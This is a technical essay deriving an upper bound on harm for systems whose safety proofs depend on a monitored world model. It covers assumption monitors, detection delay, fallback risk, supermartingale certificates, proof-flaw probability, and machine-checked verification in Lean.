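# Bounding the total probability of harm when a safety proof depends on a monitored model

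## Safety proofs, the models they rest on, and the monitors that watch them

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that an automated system will not cause some specified harm, or will cause it with at most a stated probability. Engineers have produced such proofs for railway control, for ground robots that must avoid obstacles, and for ACAS X, the next-generation collision avoidance system for aircraft. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) surveys that work. Each proof is about a *world model*, a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. Because models can be wrong, designers often add a monitor, a second program that compares incoming observations with the model and switches to a simpler controller when the two disagree.

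A system built this way can still cause harm if the proof contains a mistake, the model fails without setting off the monitor, or the alarm comes too late to help. Adding the probabilities of these three failures gives an upper bound on the total probability of harm. Most of the difficulty lies in finding a credible estimate for each probability.

### What a proof about a model establishes

Platzer's introductory example is a bouncing ball. In the model, the ball starts at rest at height H, falls under gravity g, and reverses its velocity v at the floor without losing any speed. The claim is that its height x stays between 0 and H forever. The proof rests on an equation that holds at the start and that no step can break:

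$$2gx = 2gH - v^2$$

While the ball moves through the air, both sides change at the same rate, 2gv. At a bounce, v becomes −v, so v² stays the same. Since v² is never negative, x cannot exceed H. The model keeps the ball from passing through the floor, which completes the proof.

No real ball behaves like this, because every real ball loses speed when it bounces. Platzer acknowledges this, and adds that renaming the file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" and proving it again would not make any car safer. The theorem would still be true, but it would not describe a real car, just as it does not describe a real ball. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) makes the general point that when the premises stop holding, the implication is still proved, but we are no longer justified in applying it.

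In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) write the link between model and world as an implication. If the model has the property, and the assumptions tying the model to the real system hold, then the real system has the property. If an assumption is false, we can't conclude from the implication whether the real system is safe. In the ball example, the model is wrong because a real ball bounces lower each time. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the real ball, even though that ball does stay below H.

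An argument of this form is a *model-conditional proof*. Many such proofs leave a *residual risk*, β, which is the probability of harm that the proof allows while the model holds. A common tool in these proofs is the supermartingale certificate, a function of the system's state whose average value cannot rise. Separately, π is the probability of a *proof flaw*, which means that the proof does not establish what people take it to establish. The software that checked the proof may have a bug, or the proof's assumptions may contradict one another. In the second case, as Gopinath notes, every conclusion follows in classical logic, and the proof covers no real system.

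A footnote in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple probabilistic guarantee. If a system provably meets its safety requirement over n steps as long as the model is right, and the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the real system meets the requirement with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For example, a delivery robot that takes one observation a second for a little under three hours goes through 10,000 steps. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability is about 0.99005.

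The model has up to about a 1% chance of failing along the route. *Model failure* happens at time ν, the first moment when the real system stops matching the world model, and p is the probability that this happens within one mission. The footnote's arithmetic counts every model failure as a violation because the proof guarantees nothing in those cases. It also requires interpreting ε as the chance of failure at each step, given that none has happened yet.

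### Watching the assumptions

In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016) used a model checker, a program that searches every possible behaviour of a model, to verify that a simulated delivery robot never drives into an obstacle. The robot brakes when an approaching obstacle comes within a critical distance, which is the sum of the robot's braking distance, the distance the obstacle could cover in the meantime, and a buffer. To calculate the obstacle's distance, the robot assumes a maximum obstacle speed of 0.2 in the simulation's units. The proof applies as long as real obstacles never exceed that speed. At 0.25, an obstacle can cover a quarter more ground than the robot has allowed for, and the robot may brake too late. A program running alongside therefore checks the assumption against the observed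 environment, and when the assumption fails, the robot enters a state from which it can still brake without a collision.

That program is an *assumption monitor*. The *alarm* occurs at time τ, when the monitor declares that the model has failed. The *fallback*, a simpler and supposedly safe behaviour, then takes over. Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) still build on it for cars and drones in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. A learned controller operates the vehicle under a monitor, with a verified controller as backup.

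Monitoring an assumption differs from the more familiar practice of monitoring the safety property itself. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) introduces runtime verification as analysing a system's executions as they happen instead of exploring a complete model in advance. A monitor for the property "the robot never hits an obstacle" reports a violation at the moment of impact. An assumption monitor can respond to the fast obstacle itself, perhaps a few seconds before a collision and perhaps when no collision will occur. Aniculaesei and colleagues blur the two when they write that their monitor, by finding the assumption invalid, has found the safety property violated. This treats a proof that no longer applies as an accident, even though the robot may still avoid the obstacle.

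A bouncing ball can violate its model while staying within its safety limit. Platzer derives a monitor from the ball's model, and the monitor includes a check of the energy balance between successive observations. A ball that lands at 10 metres per second and leaves at 8 fails that check on its first bounce, because its squared speed drops from 100 to 64, though its height never goes near the limit. Real machines do not match their models exactly, so a usable monitor needs some tolerance. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses monitoring to transfer guarantees from an abstract model to Autoware, an open-source driving program, and its experiment includes a search for the accuracy settings at which real runs conform to the model.

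Monitors err in two ways. A *false alarm* is an alarm raised while the model still holds, and its probability is δ. The alarm over the real ball was not a false alarm, because the model had failed, even though the failure was harmless. A *miss* is a model failure for which the monitor raises no alarm within the time allowed for detection. If an alarm follows a failure, the *detection delay* is the time from the failure to the alarm, τ − ν.

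For the robot, the delay can be very short, because a single accurate reading of 0.25 contradicts a model that allows values only up to 0.2. A single observation rarely contradicts a probabilistic model so clearly. Suppose the model puts sensor dropouts at one reading in a thousand and the true rate rises to one in a hundred. Any single dropout is compatible with both rates, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence. Some monitors do this by placing notional bets against the model and raising the alarm once the winnings are large. Until the fallback acts, the system runs without a valid proof. The *post-failure hazard rate*, h, is an upper bound on the probability of harm per observation during this period.

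Gopinath wants monitors to distinguish three conditions (established, violated and unknown) and warns that detecting no violation does not prove that a premise holds, unless someone has separately shown the monitor to be complete. An assumption can also fail between two observations, and if it can fail arbitrarily fast before an irreversible action, periodic checking cannot protect it. Gopinath also requires that the fallback not depend on the premise whose failure triggered it. A delivery robot whose emergency braking still assumed a top obstacle speed of 0.2 would violate this requirement.

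*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls for each monitored assumption to have a specified signal and update rate, a threshold, a required response with a deadline, and an authority responsible for resolving the event. This is possible only if someone has written the assumption down. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, and found that authors often underspecify their assumptions about sensing and perception and rarely state their assumptions about neural networks. For a robot that finds obstacles with a neural network, those are surely among the first assumptions to monitor.

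### Two rules of probability, and two kinds of uncertainty

The rule of *total probability* splits an event over cases that do not overlap and that together cover everything. Let M be the case in which the model holds for the whole mission, and F the case in which it fails at some point. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm} \mid M)\,P(M) + P(\text{harm} \mid F)\,P(F)$$

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose the robot's proof allows a residual risk of β = 0.0001, and take p = 0.01. The first product is at most 0.0001. The proof gives no information about harm after a model failure, so without a monitor the only safe value for P(harm | F) is 1, and the total comes to 0.0101. Now let the verification team improve the proof a hundredfold, to β = 0.000001. The total falls to 0.010001, which is hardly any improvement. Nearly all of the bound comes from the case that the proof does not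 reach, and a monitor with a good fallback is a way of bringing that part down.

The *union bound* is cruder. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. This holds whether or not the events are independent, but the sum can be too high because it counts overlaps more than once. For the robot, 10,000 steps at one in a million each give 0.01, against 0.00995 from the footnote's multiplication. The union bound is only slightly looser here, and it doesn't need the condition on ε. The difference grows over longer runs. At a million steps, the sum reaches 1 and no longer gives a useful bound, while the multiplication still guarantees a 37% chance of completing the run safely.

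Both rules apply to any probabilities, and two kinds matter here. Some describe chance in the world (aleatory uncertainty), such as how often a fast trolley comes down the corridor. Others describe someone's ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). A given proof either has a flaw or doesn't, so a 1% probability of a flaw measures doubt about which is true. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) lists both kinds of uncertainty as things that can invalidate a design-time assumption once a system is running. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* argues that popular definitions of the two contradict each other, but for a risk sum it is enough to separate what varies from one mission to the next from what is fixed but unknown.

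A model that fails at random in 1% of missions and a model with a 1% chance of being wrong from the start pose the same risk over one mission, but the risks differ greatly over a hundred. In the first case, the chance of at least one failure in the series is 63%. In the second, there is a 99% chance that no mission is affected and a 1% chance that all of them are. The expected number of failures is one in both cases. The two kinds of probability can be added only if every term is read as a degree of belief, which makes the total a degree of belief too, rather than an accident rate.

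### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to rest the safety of advanced AI systems on proofs of this kind. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose "guaranteed safe" AI with three components: a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a quantitative bound, that the system meets the specification relative to the model. They argue that testing alone can find faults but cannot bound the ones it misses. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy rests on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. That seems fair, but someone still has to find ε. They also want the model to be monitorable at run time, and they call for a trustworthy backup because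 some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, cannot safely be switched off.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £59 million programme that began with much the same aim and runs until the end of 2027. In the May 2026 revision of the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million intended for machine learning to tools for modelling and verification, with cybersecurity as the first application. ARIA also dropped a planned call for cyber-physical projects, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. It now invites proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The thesis still includes run-time monitoring as "defense-in-depth", to check that observations are consistent with the mathematical model of the environment. Ammann also describes possible later systems in which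 one certificate covers the combined behaviour of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. A quantitative certificate of this kind would need figures for all three components.

### The bound in words

Applied to the routes by which a monitored system can cause harm, the union bound gives, informally:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\text{harm}) \le{}& \text{error in the proof} \\
&+ \text{chance that the model fails and no alarm comes in time} \\
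&+ \text{chance of harm after the model fails but before an alarm takes effect}
\end{aligned}
$$

The proof term covers both the residual risk β and the possibility of a flaw, π. How useful the sum is depends on which of its terms can be estimated and how well. It also depends on false alarms, which the sum leaves out. Each false alarm stops a delivery unnecessarily, so the robot's operators will want a less sensitive monitor, which is slower to raise the alarm and misses more. How much this would increase the second and third terms remains to be estimated.

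## Deriving the bound, and the terms it usually leaves out

To turn the sum into an inequality, we have to specify when each event happens. We then see two more routes to harm, both after the fallback has taken over.

### The times, and a running example

A mission has T observations, numbered from 1 to T. After each observation arrives, the monitor decides whether to raise the alarm, then the controller in charge acts, and harm may follow before the next observation. The model fails at observation ν, the alarm comes at τ, and the first harm comes at σ. If one of these never happens, its time is infinite. The fallback needs r observations to take effect, so it controls the system from τ + r onwards.

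This assumes that the model breaks at a definite moment. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, recommend stating assumptions as safety properties, which, if they fail, fail at a specific instant. "No obstacle ever moves faster than 0.2" is a safety property, but "Every obstacle eventually moves out of the way" is not, because an obstacle that has blocked the corridor for an hour may still move. A proof that relies on the second assumption therefore has no ν. For a probabilistic model, ν is the first observation not drawn from the model's distribution, even if the reading looks ordinary. A model that was wrong from the start fails at ν = 1.

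The delivery robot's route takes a little under three hours, now with ten observations a second. The values below are illustrative, not measured on a real robot.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Mission length, T | 100,000 observations |
| Probability that the model fails within the mission, p | 0.01 |
| Residual risk, β | 0.0001 |
| Probability of a proof flaw, π | 0.0001 |
| Post-failure hazard rate, h | 0.00001 per observation |
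| Reaction time of the fallback, r | 0 |
| Probability of harm under the fallback | 0 to begin with |

The hazard rate h must be an upper limit on the chance that harm occurs before the next observation. This must hold at every observation after the failure and before the fallback acts, whatever has happened so far. Limiting the average chance is not enough. Suppose a failed model leads to harm in 10% of cases, always within the first 100 observations. The average over 10,000 observations is 0.00001 per observation, but the average over the first 100 is 0.001.

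The value in the table is for a system in which an undetected failure would take about a whole mission, on average, to cause harm. In other systems, harm can come much sooner. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) simulated an aircraft that steered along a runway using a camera and a neural network trained on clear mornings. When rain began 20 seconds into the run, all 20 simulated aircraft ran off the runway.

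### Five ways to come to harm

Harm within the mission (σ ≤ T) falls into one of five cases. If the fallback was in control when the harm occurred, the alarm that triggered it was either true or false. If the fallback was not in control, either the model still held, or it had failed and the alarm came late or not at all.

| Case | Condition on the times |
|---|---|
| Harm while the model holds | σ < ν and σ < τ + r |
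| Failure with no alarm | ν ≤ σ and τ > T |
| Failure with an alarm too late to help | ν ≤ σ < τ + r and τ ≤ T |
| Harm under the fallback after a true alarm | ν ≤ τ and τ + r ≤ σ |
| Harm under the fallback after a false alarm | τ < ν and τ + r ≤ σ |

Every harmful mission belongs to exactly one row, so the five probabilities add up to P(harm) with no approximation. The "too late" row includes the easily forgotten case in which a false alarm sounds, the model then fails, and harm occurs before the fallback has taken over. This can happen only if r is greater than zero.

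The next step is to replace each probability with something that one might be able to estimate. The first is the probability of harm while the model holds. If the proof is sound, this is at most β, though that claim needs more care than it usually gets. The proof is flawed with probability π, and in that case the only safe assumption is that harm is certain. The probability of harm while the model holds is therefore at most π + β.

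The two rows for harm after a failure but before the fallback acts go together. Write D for the detection delay, τ − ν, and choose any number of observations d. If the alarm comes more than d observations after the failure, or never, assume that harm follows. Among missions with a model failure, this has probability P(D > d). If the alarm comes within d observations, the system runs without a valid proof from ν until just before τ + r, which is at most d + r observations. Each of these adds at most h to the probability of harm, by the union bound. Since all of this happens only in missions where the model fails, the two rows together contribute at most

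$$p\,\big[\,P(D>d) + h\,(d+r)\,\big]$$

That leaves the fallback. Let f_true be the probability that harm occurs under the fallback once a true alarm has handed control to it, and f_false the same probability after a false alarm. True alarms happen in at most a fraction p of missions and false alarms in a fraction δ. The whole inequality is then

$$P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \pi + \beta \;+\; p\,\big[P(D>d) + h(d+r)\big] \;+\; p\,f_{\text{true}} \;+\; \delta\,f_{\text{false}}$$

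The familiar sum of proof error, misses and late alarms ends with the square bracket. People who use it are assuming that f_true and f_false are zero, usually without saying so.

### What it takes for the fallback terms to vanish

Zero is sometimes the right value. A robot that stops in an empty corridor is probably safe there, but a drone that loses its vision over a busy road cannot safely land there. Sinha and colleagues observe that earlier work on triggering a fallback often assumed that the fallback was safe. Their method makes the main controller plan for the fallback, so that if a sensor fails at any step, the drone can reach a region where it can stay safe without that sensor. In a simulated road crossing, their drone slowed down and kept to the near side until it had found an emergency route to the far side. A version that waited until the fault to plan its emergency route crash-landed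 on the road.

This kind of planning removes both fallback terms, because the emergency route is safe whether the alarm was true or false. But the drone uses the route planned at the observation before the alarm, which is reliable only if the position estimate was still good then. If the alarm comes even one observation late, the drone may follow a route that starts from the wrong place. Sinha and colleagues therefore require the alarm at or before the first faulty estimate, which amounts to setting d = 0 and counting every later alarm as a miss. The delay can therefore affect f_true. A fallback tested only from good starting positions may do worse when it takes over from a system that has been going wrong for a minute.

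Their final guarantee consists almost entirely of the miss term. The probability of harm is at most a chosen tolerance, plus 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of perception faults in the calibration data, plus a penalty for any difference between calibration and deployment. With 99 recorded faults, 1/(N + 1) is 0.01. Reducing it to 0.0001 would take 9,999 faults. The guarantee ignores how rare faults are, which is the same as setting p = 1. If one could defend p = 0.01, 99 faults would be enough to bring that term to 0.0001. The penalty is harder to deal with because, they say, it has no tight bound without further assumptions.

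For the robot, the false-alarm term may well be the larger of the two. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) ran their monitors with a false-alarm tolerance of 5%. At that tolerance (δ = 0.05), the robot would hand over to its fallback on false alarms up to five times as often as on true ones. Suppose the fallback causes harm once in a hundred uses, whether the alarm is true or false. True alarms then add at most 0.0001 to the bound and false alarms at most 0.0005, which is five times the residual risk that the verification team worked to achieve. Besides this harm, false alarms also cause the robot to miss deliveries.

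### Harm before the failure

The split by total probability used β for the probability of harm given that the model holds throughout the mission. But suppose the robot hits a shelf at observation 40,000 and the model fails at observation 60,000. The model did not hold throughout, so β does not cover the collision. The collision also came before the failure, so the terms for misses and late alarms do not cover it either, and the sum omits it.

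Conditioning on the model having held can also change the odds. Giacobbe and colleagues use the example of a robot that starts 10 units from its target. At each step it moves forward by 0.01 units or slips back by the same amount, and the model puts the chance of a slip at one in four. Slips are actually more likely on a hill between 7 and 3 units from the target, so the model fails once the robot gets past 7, which takes about 600 steps on average. In any 1,000-step mission where the model held throughout, the robot never got past 7, so it must have slipped at least 350 times, compared with the roughly 250 slips the model predicts. If every slip carried a small risk of tipping over, these missions would be more dangerous than the model predicts, even though the model held at every step.

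We need to bound the probability that harm occurs before the failure, whether or not a failure follows. A supermartingale certificate bounds this probability. It is a function B of the system's state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every harmful state, and starts at β or below. While the model holds, the expected next value of B, given everything so far, is at most its current value.

A toy version for the delivery robot is easy to construct. Suppose the robot sets off with four notches of clearance from a shelf and hits the shelf at zero. In the model, each observation adds a notch with probability 10/11 and removes one with probability 1/11. With m notches of clearance, let B = 10⁻ᵐ. A step away from the shelf divides B by ten and a step towards it multiplies B by ten, so the average next value is

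$$\tfrac{10}{11}\cdot\tfrac{1}{10}B + \tfrac{1}{11}\cdot 10\,B \;=\; B$$

The average never rises, B equals 1 at the shelf, and it starts at 10⁻⁴, which is the β of the running example.

Now follow B through a real mission, whose model may fail. If harm occurs, freeze the value at that point. If the model fails first, or the fallback takes over first, set the value to zero and leave it there. Call the result Z. While the model holds, Z cannot rise on average, because B cannot. Setting it to zero can only lower it, because B is never negative. The average of Z at the end of the mission is therefore still at most β. In missions where harm came first, Z ends at 1 or more, and in all others it ends at zero or above. Hence

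$$P(\sigma<\nu,\ \sigma<\tau+r,\ \sigma\le T)\;\le\;E[Z_T]\;\le\;Z_0\;\le\;\beta$$

The mission with a collision at 40,000 and a failure at 60,000 now counts, because Z froze at the collision. The argument doesn't require failures to be independent of where the robot goes, so it still holds on the hill. It follows from the optional stopping theorem, which *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions* (2025) explains as the fact that no strategic choice of stopping time can increase the expected value of a supermartingale. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses a similar argument to prove Ville's inequality in a few lines. The inequality bounds the probability that such a process ever crosses a given level.

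Control theorists call certificates of this type stochastic barrier functions. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* used them to bound the probability of reaching an unsafe set. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) defines a stopped process but then, to simplify the presentation, assumes that the state never leaves its permitted space and drops the stopping. That is reasonable inside a model, but a bound for a system whose model may fail has to include the stopping.

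The same point applies to false alarms. Giacobbe and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their monitor does not raise an alarm before the certificate's condition first fails. Their δ therefore covers a false alarm even if the condition fails later in the mission, a case that a guarantee only for missions in which the condition never fails would leave out.

### Proofs about whole runs

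Many proofs instead show that if the assumption holds for the whole run, no harm occurs during it. The implication Li and colleagues use to transfer a guarantee from the model to the world has this form, because their assumption is true or false of an entire configuration and does not refer to time.

Suppose a proof assumes fewer than 100 sensor dropouts in a mission, but in the robot's building dropouts come only in bursts of 100 or more. Any mission that satisfies the assumption then has no dropouts. If the robot never collides without dropouts, the theorem "no collision in any mission with fewer than 100 dropouts" is true. It is true even if the robot hits a shelf at the tenth dropout of every burst, because at least ninety more always follow and the mission then violates the assumption. A monitor that counts dropouts would raise its alarm at the hundredth, ninety dropouts after the crash.

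In earlier work, Abadi and Lamport wrote specifications as "the assumption implies the guarantee". They gave up that form because it lets a system break its guarantee first, as long as the environment breaks the assumption later. They adopted a stronger form, in which the guarantee must hold through time n + 1 if the assumption holds through time n. They add that both forms allow the same implementations, because a system could exploit the difference only by predicting that its environment was about to violate the assumption. That is a good defence when the environment is unpredictable, but in the building with the bursts, anyone can predict the hundredth dropout from the tenth.

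A system may also be able to cause the failure. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014), a paper on constructing controllers automatically from specifications, compares this to a football coach who promises to win if no player gets injured, then injures a player near the end of the match. In its technical example, a controller must answer every request at the next step. It may assume that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats a request before receiving an answer. If the controller never answers, these assumptions cannot both hold, so it satisfies the specification. A stricter reading, which some synthesis tools use, rules this out by requiring safety guarantees to last at least as long as the safety assumptions. The certificate argument still holds for a controller that provokes failures, but p must then be the failure probability with that controller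 in charge.

A whole-run proof can often be rescued when a run stops obeying the model at ν, by replacing the rest of the run with an imagined future drawn from the model. The imagined run obeys the model throughout, so its probability of harm is at most β, and it includes all the harm that came before ν. This works only if harm happens at a definite step and every beginning that obeys the model has a continuation that also obeys it. The second condition fails in the building with the bursts, because no mission can have ten dropouts and then stop.

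The rescue should apply to results like those that Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023) compute in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*. For each state of a model, they find the lowest probability of staying out of the unsafe states for the next T steps and store it in a table for use at run time. The cut makes sense here because the system enters an unsafe state at a definite step. Their proof about the real system has to be conditional, and it shows that the estimates are conservative if the model is conservative and the state estimator is well calibrated.

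### Where to cut the delay

In the bracket P(D > d) + h(d + r), a miss is a delay longer than d, so a monitor's miss rate is defined only once d is chosen. Any d gives a valid bound, and changing d shifts probability between the two terms without changing the monitor. In one experiment by Giacobbe and colleagues, a simulated building lost 12% more heat than its certificate allowed for. Their best monitor detected the problem in all 50 runs, with a median delay of 732 observations. About half of those runs count as misses if d is just below 732, and none do if d is above the longest delay.

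The monitor gives little or no benefit when d is very small or very large. With d = 0, a monitor that needs time to collect evidence misses almost every failure, so the bracket is close to 1. With d = 100,000 and the robot's h, the delay part alone equals 1. In both cases, model failures contribute about p = 0.01, the same as with no monitor. The monitor helps only at intermediate values of d, and how much it helps depends on how quickly P(D > d) falls as d grows.

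Some of the statistics of change detection already works with such a cut. The standard aim is to minimise the average delay, which can be short even when a few failures go unnoticed for hours. Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, instead maximise the probability that the alarm comes within a fixed window after the change. All alarms inside the window count equally, and a later one counts as a miss. The length of the window affects which monitor is best. If only the first observation after the change counts, the optimal rule uses only the current observation. With a longer window, it pools the recent evidence. *Infinite Factorial Linear Dynamical Systems for Transient Signal Detection* (2025) has a similar definition and takes the worst case over all times at which the change might happen, which is useful here because nobody is likely to know when in a mission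 the model will fail.

Most errors from mismatched definitions occur at this cut. Suppose one team reports the fraction of failures that never raise an alarm, and another multiplies h by the median delay. In the building experiment, the first number would be zero, since the monitor caught every run. The second would cover only 732 observations, so neither term would include any harm after that point in the slower half of the runs. The opposite mistake is to count every alarm after d as a miss and also include the full length of the late delays in the second term. This counts the same harm twice, so the bound is too high but still valid.

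The failure time ν is when the distribution changes, which may be, say, an hour before the first strange reading in the log. If an engineer sets ν at that reading instead, any harm during that hour is wrongly counted as occurring before the failure, where β is supposed to cover it, even though the certificate had already stopped applying. The measured delays are also too short. A smaller problem arises when a failure occurs near the end of a mission, because the mission may end before the alarm sounds. Measuring D as if the observations had continued keeps such missions from counting as misses, and the bound still holds.

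### Sums above 1, and what the adding wastes

The right-hand side can exceed 1, and a bound above 1 carries no information. Capping the bracket at 1 partly fixes this, and is valid because harm after a failure cannot be more likely than the failure. With a harmless fallback, the bound for the robot's mission is then at most π + β + p = 0.0102, the value without a monitor. The cap is not enough over long periods. Over a hundred such missions, the unmonitored sum is 1.02, so the argument gives no useful bound at that scale without a monitor or a smaller p, though this does not mean that the robot is certain to hit something.

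The five cases do not overlap, so adding their probabilities counts no event twice. The bound overestimates harm when estimates replace the exact probabilities. Adding up the hazard over a short delay overestimates it very little, but treating every miss as certain harm overestimates it much more. If the model is equally likely to fail at any point in the mission, no alarm ever comes, and harm arrives at exactly the rate h, then only about 37% of failures lead to harm before the mission ends, but the bound counts all of them as harmful.

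A team that trusts h for the whole mission can avoid most of this by replacing the bracket with h times the average number of observations between the failure and the fallback. But the team would then have to know how a broken system behaves hours after the failure. The version with the cut needs h only for the first d + r observations and assumes the worst after that. This seems the better choice for most systems, because there is least data about faults that go unnoticed for hours.

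The sum holds even if the failures are dependent. Heavy rain, for example, could break the model, blind the monitor and make the floor slippery for the fallback. But each factor has to be measured on the missions it describes: P(D > d) is the miss probability among real model failures, and f_true is the fallback's record after real alarms. A miss rate measured on faults that engineers injected in dry conditions is a different quantity, and multiplying it by p brings back the independence assumption that the derivation avoided.

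## How likely the proof itself is to be wrong

The first two terms of the bound, π and β, have different sources, although people call both "proof error". The residual risk β is a result of the proof, and anyone who redoes the algebra of the robot's toy certificate will get the same 10⁻⁴. The term π is the chance that the algebra contains a mistake or concerns the wrong statement or the wrong machine. It has to come from outside the proof, because a line in the certificate giving the proof a 99.99% chance of being correct would itself need checking.

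Over a hundred missions, the union bound includes β a hundred times, for a total of 0.01, but π only once, because any flaw in the proof is there from the start. The drawback is that if the operators buy a thousand robots with the same proof, one flaw puts all of them at risk.

### When a flaw is likelier than the computed risk

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied calculations that put the risk of some catastrophe extremely low, such as the safety assessments of the Large Hadron Collider. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument in the report is sound. The report can give only P(X | A), while what we want to know is

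$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose the report computes a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe, arguments of its kind are flawed one time in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if the argument is flawed. The case where the argument is sound then contributes about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Reducing the computed risk to one in a trillion would lower the total by only about a tenth of one percent.

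The robot's bound is more conservative because it treats a flawed proof as certain to cause harm. With β at one in a billion and π at one in a thousand, the two terms add up to about one in a thousand. Relaxing that assumption requires evidence independent of the proof, such as test runs. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Three hundred harmless test missions would therefore support an upper bound of about 1% on the probability of harm per mission, but only under the tested conditions.

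When the computed risk is one in a billion, practically any other value is higher, so a flaw in the argument would probably mean that the report understates the risk. Ord and colleagues accept that for risks in general, a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower than claimed. They also point out that the correction hardly matters for moderate risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%.

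Ord and colleagues base their failure rate of one in a thousand mainly on retractions. An analysis of MEDLINE, a large biomedical database, found that journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers. Its statistical model gave a rate of between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, since many flawed papers are never retracted. To estimate how often people make calculation mistakes, they used data from hospitals, where dose errors affect about 1–2% of drug administrations. They judged that one mistake per thousand simple calculations "does not seem unreasonable". At that rate, an argument with a thousand calculations would have a 63% chance of containing at least one mistake, if mistakes were independent.

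None of these figures comes from safety proofs. A retraction rate also covers more than π does, since a paper can fail because its theory or its model was inadequate. In the robot's bound, p already covers an inadequate world model, so a team that took π from retraction rates would count some modelling errors twice. The formula is sound, but the retraction figures are too remote from verified software to serve as more than a warning against trusting tiny values of β.

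### What machine checking removes

Engineers no longer have to check long proofs by hand. In Lean, a widely used language for writing mathematics and programs, a core program called the kernel checks each proof. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that other software may search for a proof by any method, because the kernel determines whether the result is valid. A proof that passes should contain no calculation slips, such as a dropped minus sign, however long it is, so the estimate of one slip per thousand calculations does not apply to it.

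The record of verified software mostly supports this reply. In 2011, Yang and colleagues used Csmith, a generator of random test programs, to look for bugs in C compilers, including CompCert, whose optimisation passes have machine-checked proofs. They found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end and none in the verified passes, according to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reviewed and tested three verified systems and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the systems to the network and the operating system. The others were in specifications and verification tools, and none were in the protocols.

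In a more recent test, run in April 2026 and reported on kirancodes.me, an AI agent used fuzzers, programs that bombard software with malformed input, to attack lean-zip. Lean-zip is a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents built and proved correct in Lean. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and completed 105,823,818 executions. They found no memory faults in the verified code, but they found two bugs outside it. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code on which every compiled Lean program depends. A malicious 156-byte file could trigger either bug.

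The 105 million clean runs can't be converted into a failure rate, because fuzzers choose inputs to cause trouble rather than sampling ordinary use. They are also much better at detecting crashes than wrong answers. Still, all three studies found faults at the edges of the proved part. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, argue that a safety proof moves the remaining risk to places such as the checker and the match between the proof and the deployed system. The specification may also contain faults.

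### Proving the wrong statement

The main theorem about lean-zip is that compressing any file smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A pair of programs that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. Ruling out such programs requires further theorems about the compressed format, and lean-zip has some.

Software can find some faulty specifications. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a set of checkers for theorem statements in Lean. One searches small values for a counterexample. Another looks for assumptions that contradict each other, such as x < 0 and x > 0.

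Other faults are harder to spot. *ProofVMM* (2026), an audit method for Lean proofs, includes a warning about functions that return a default value where ordinary mathematics leaves them undefined. In Lean, the greatest lower bound of an empty set of real numbers is 0. Suppose the robot's team wants to prove that the robot stops within five seconds of an alarm. They define the stopping time as the greatest lower bound of all times at which the speed is zero, and prove that it is at most five. If the robot never stops, the set of such times is empty, so the stopping time is 0, the theorem is true, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

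*ProofVMM* scores whether a proof is complete separately from whether its statement matches what people meant. In one contribution it covers, the kernel had accepted 21 supporting theorems, but none of them was a step toward proving the main result, which remained unproved.

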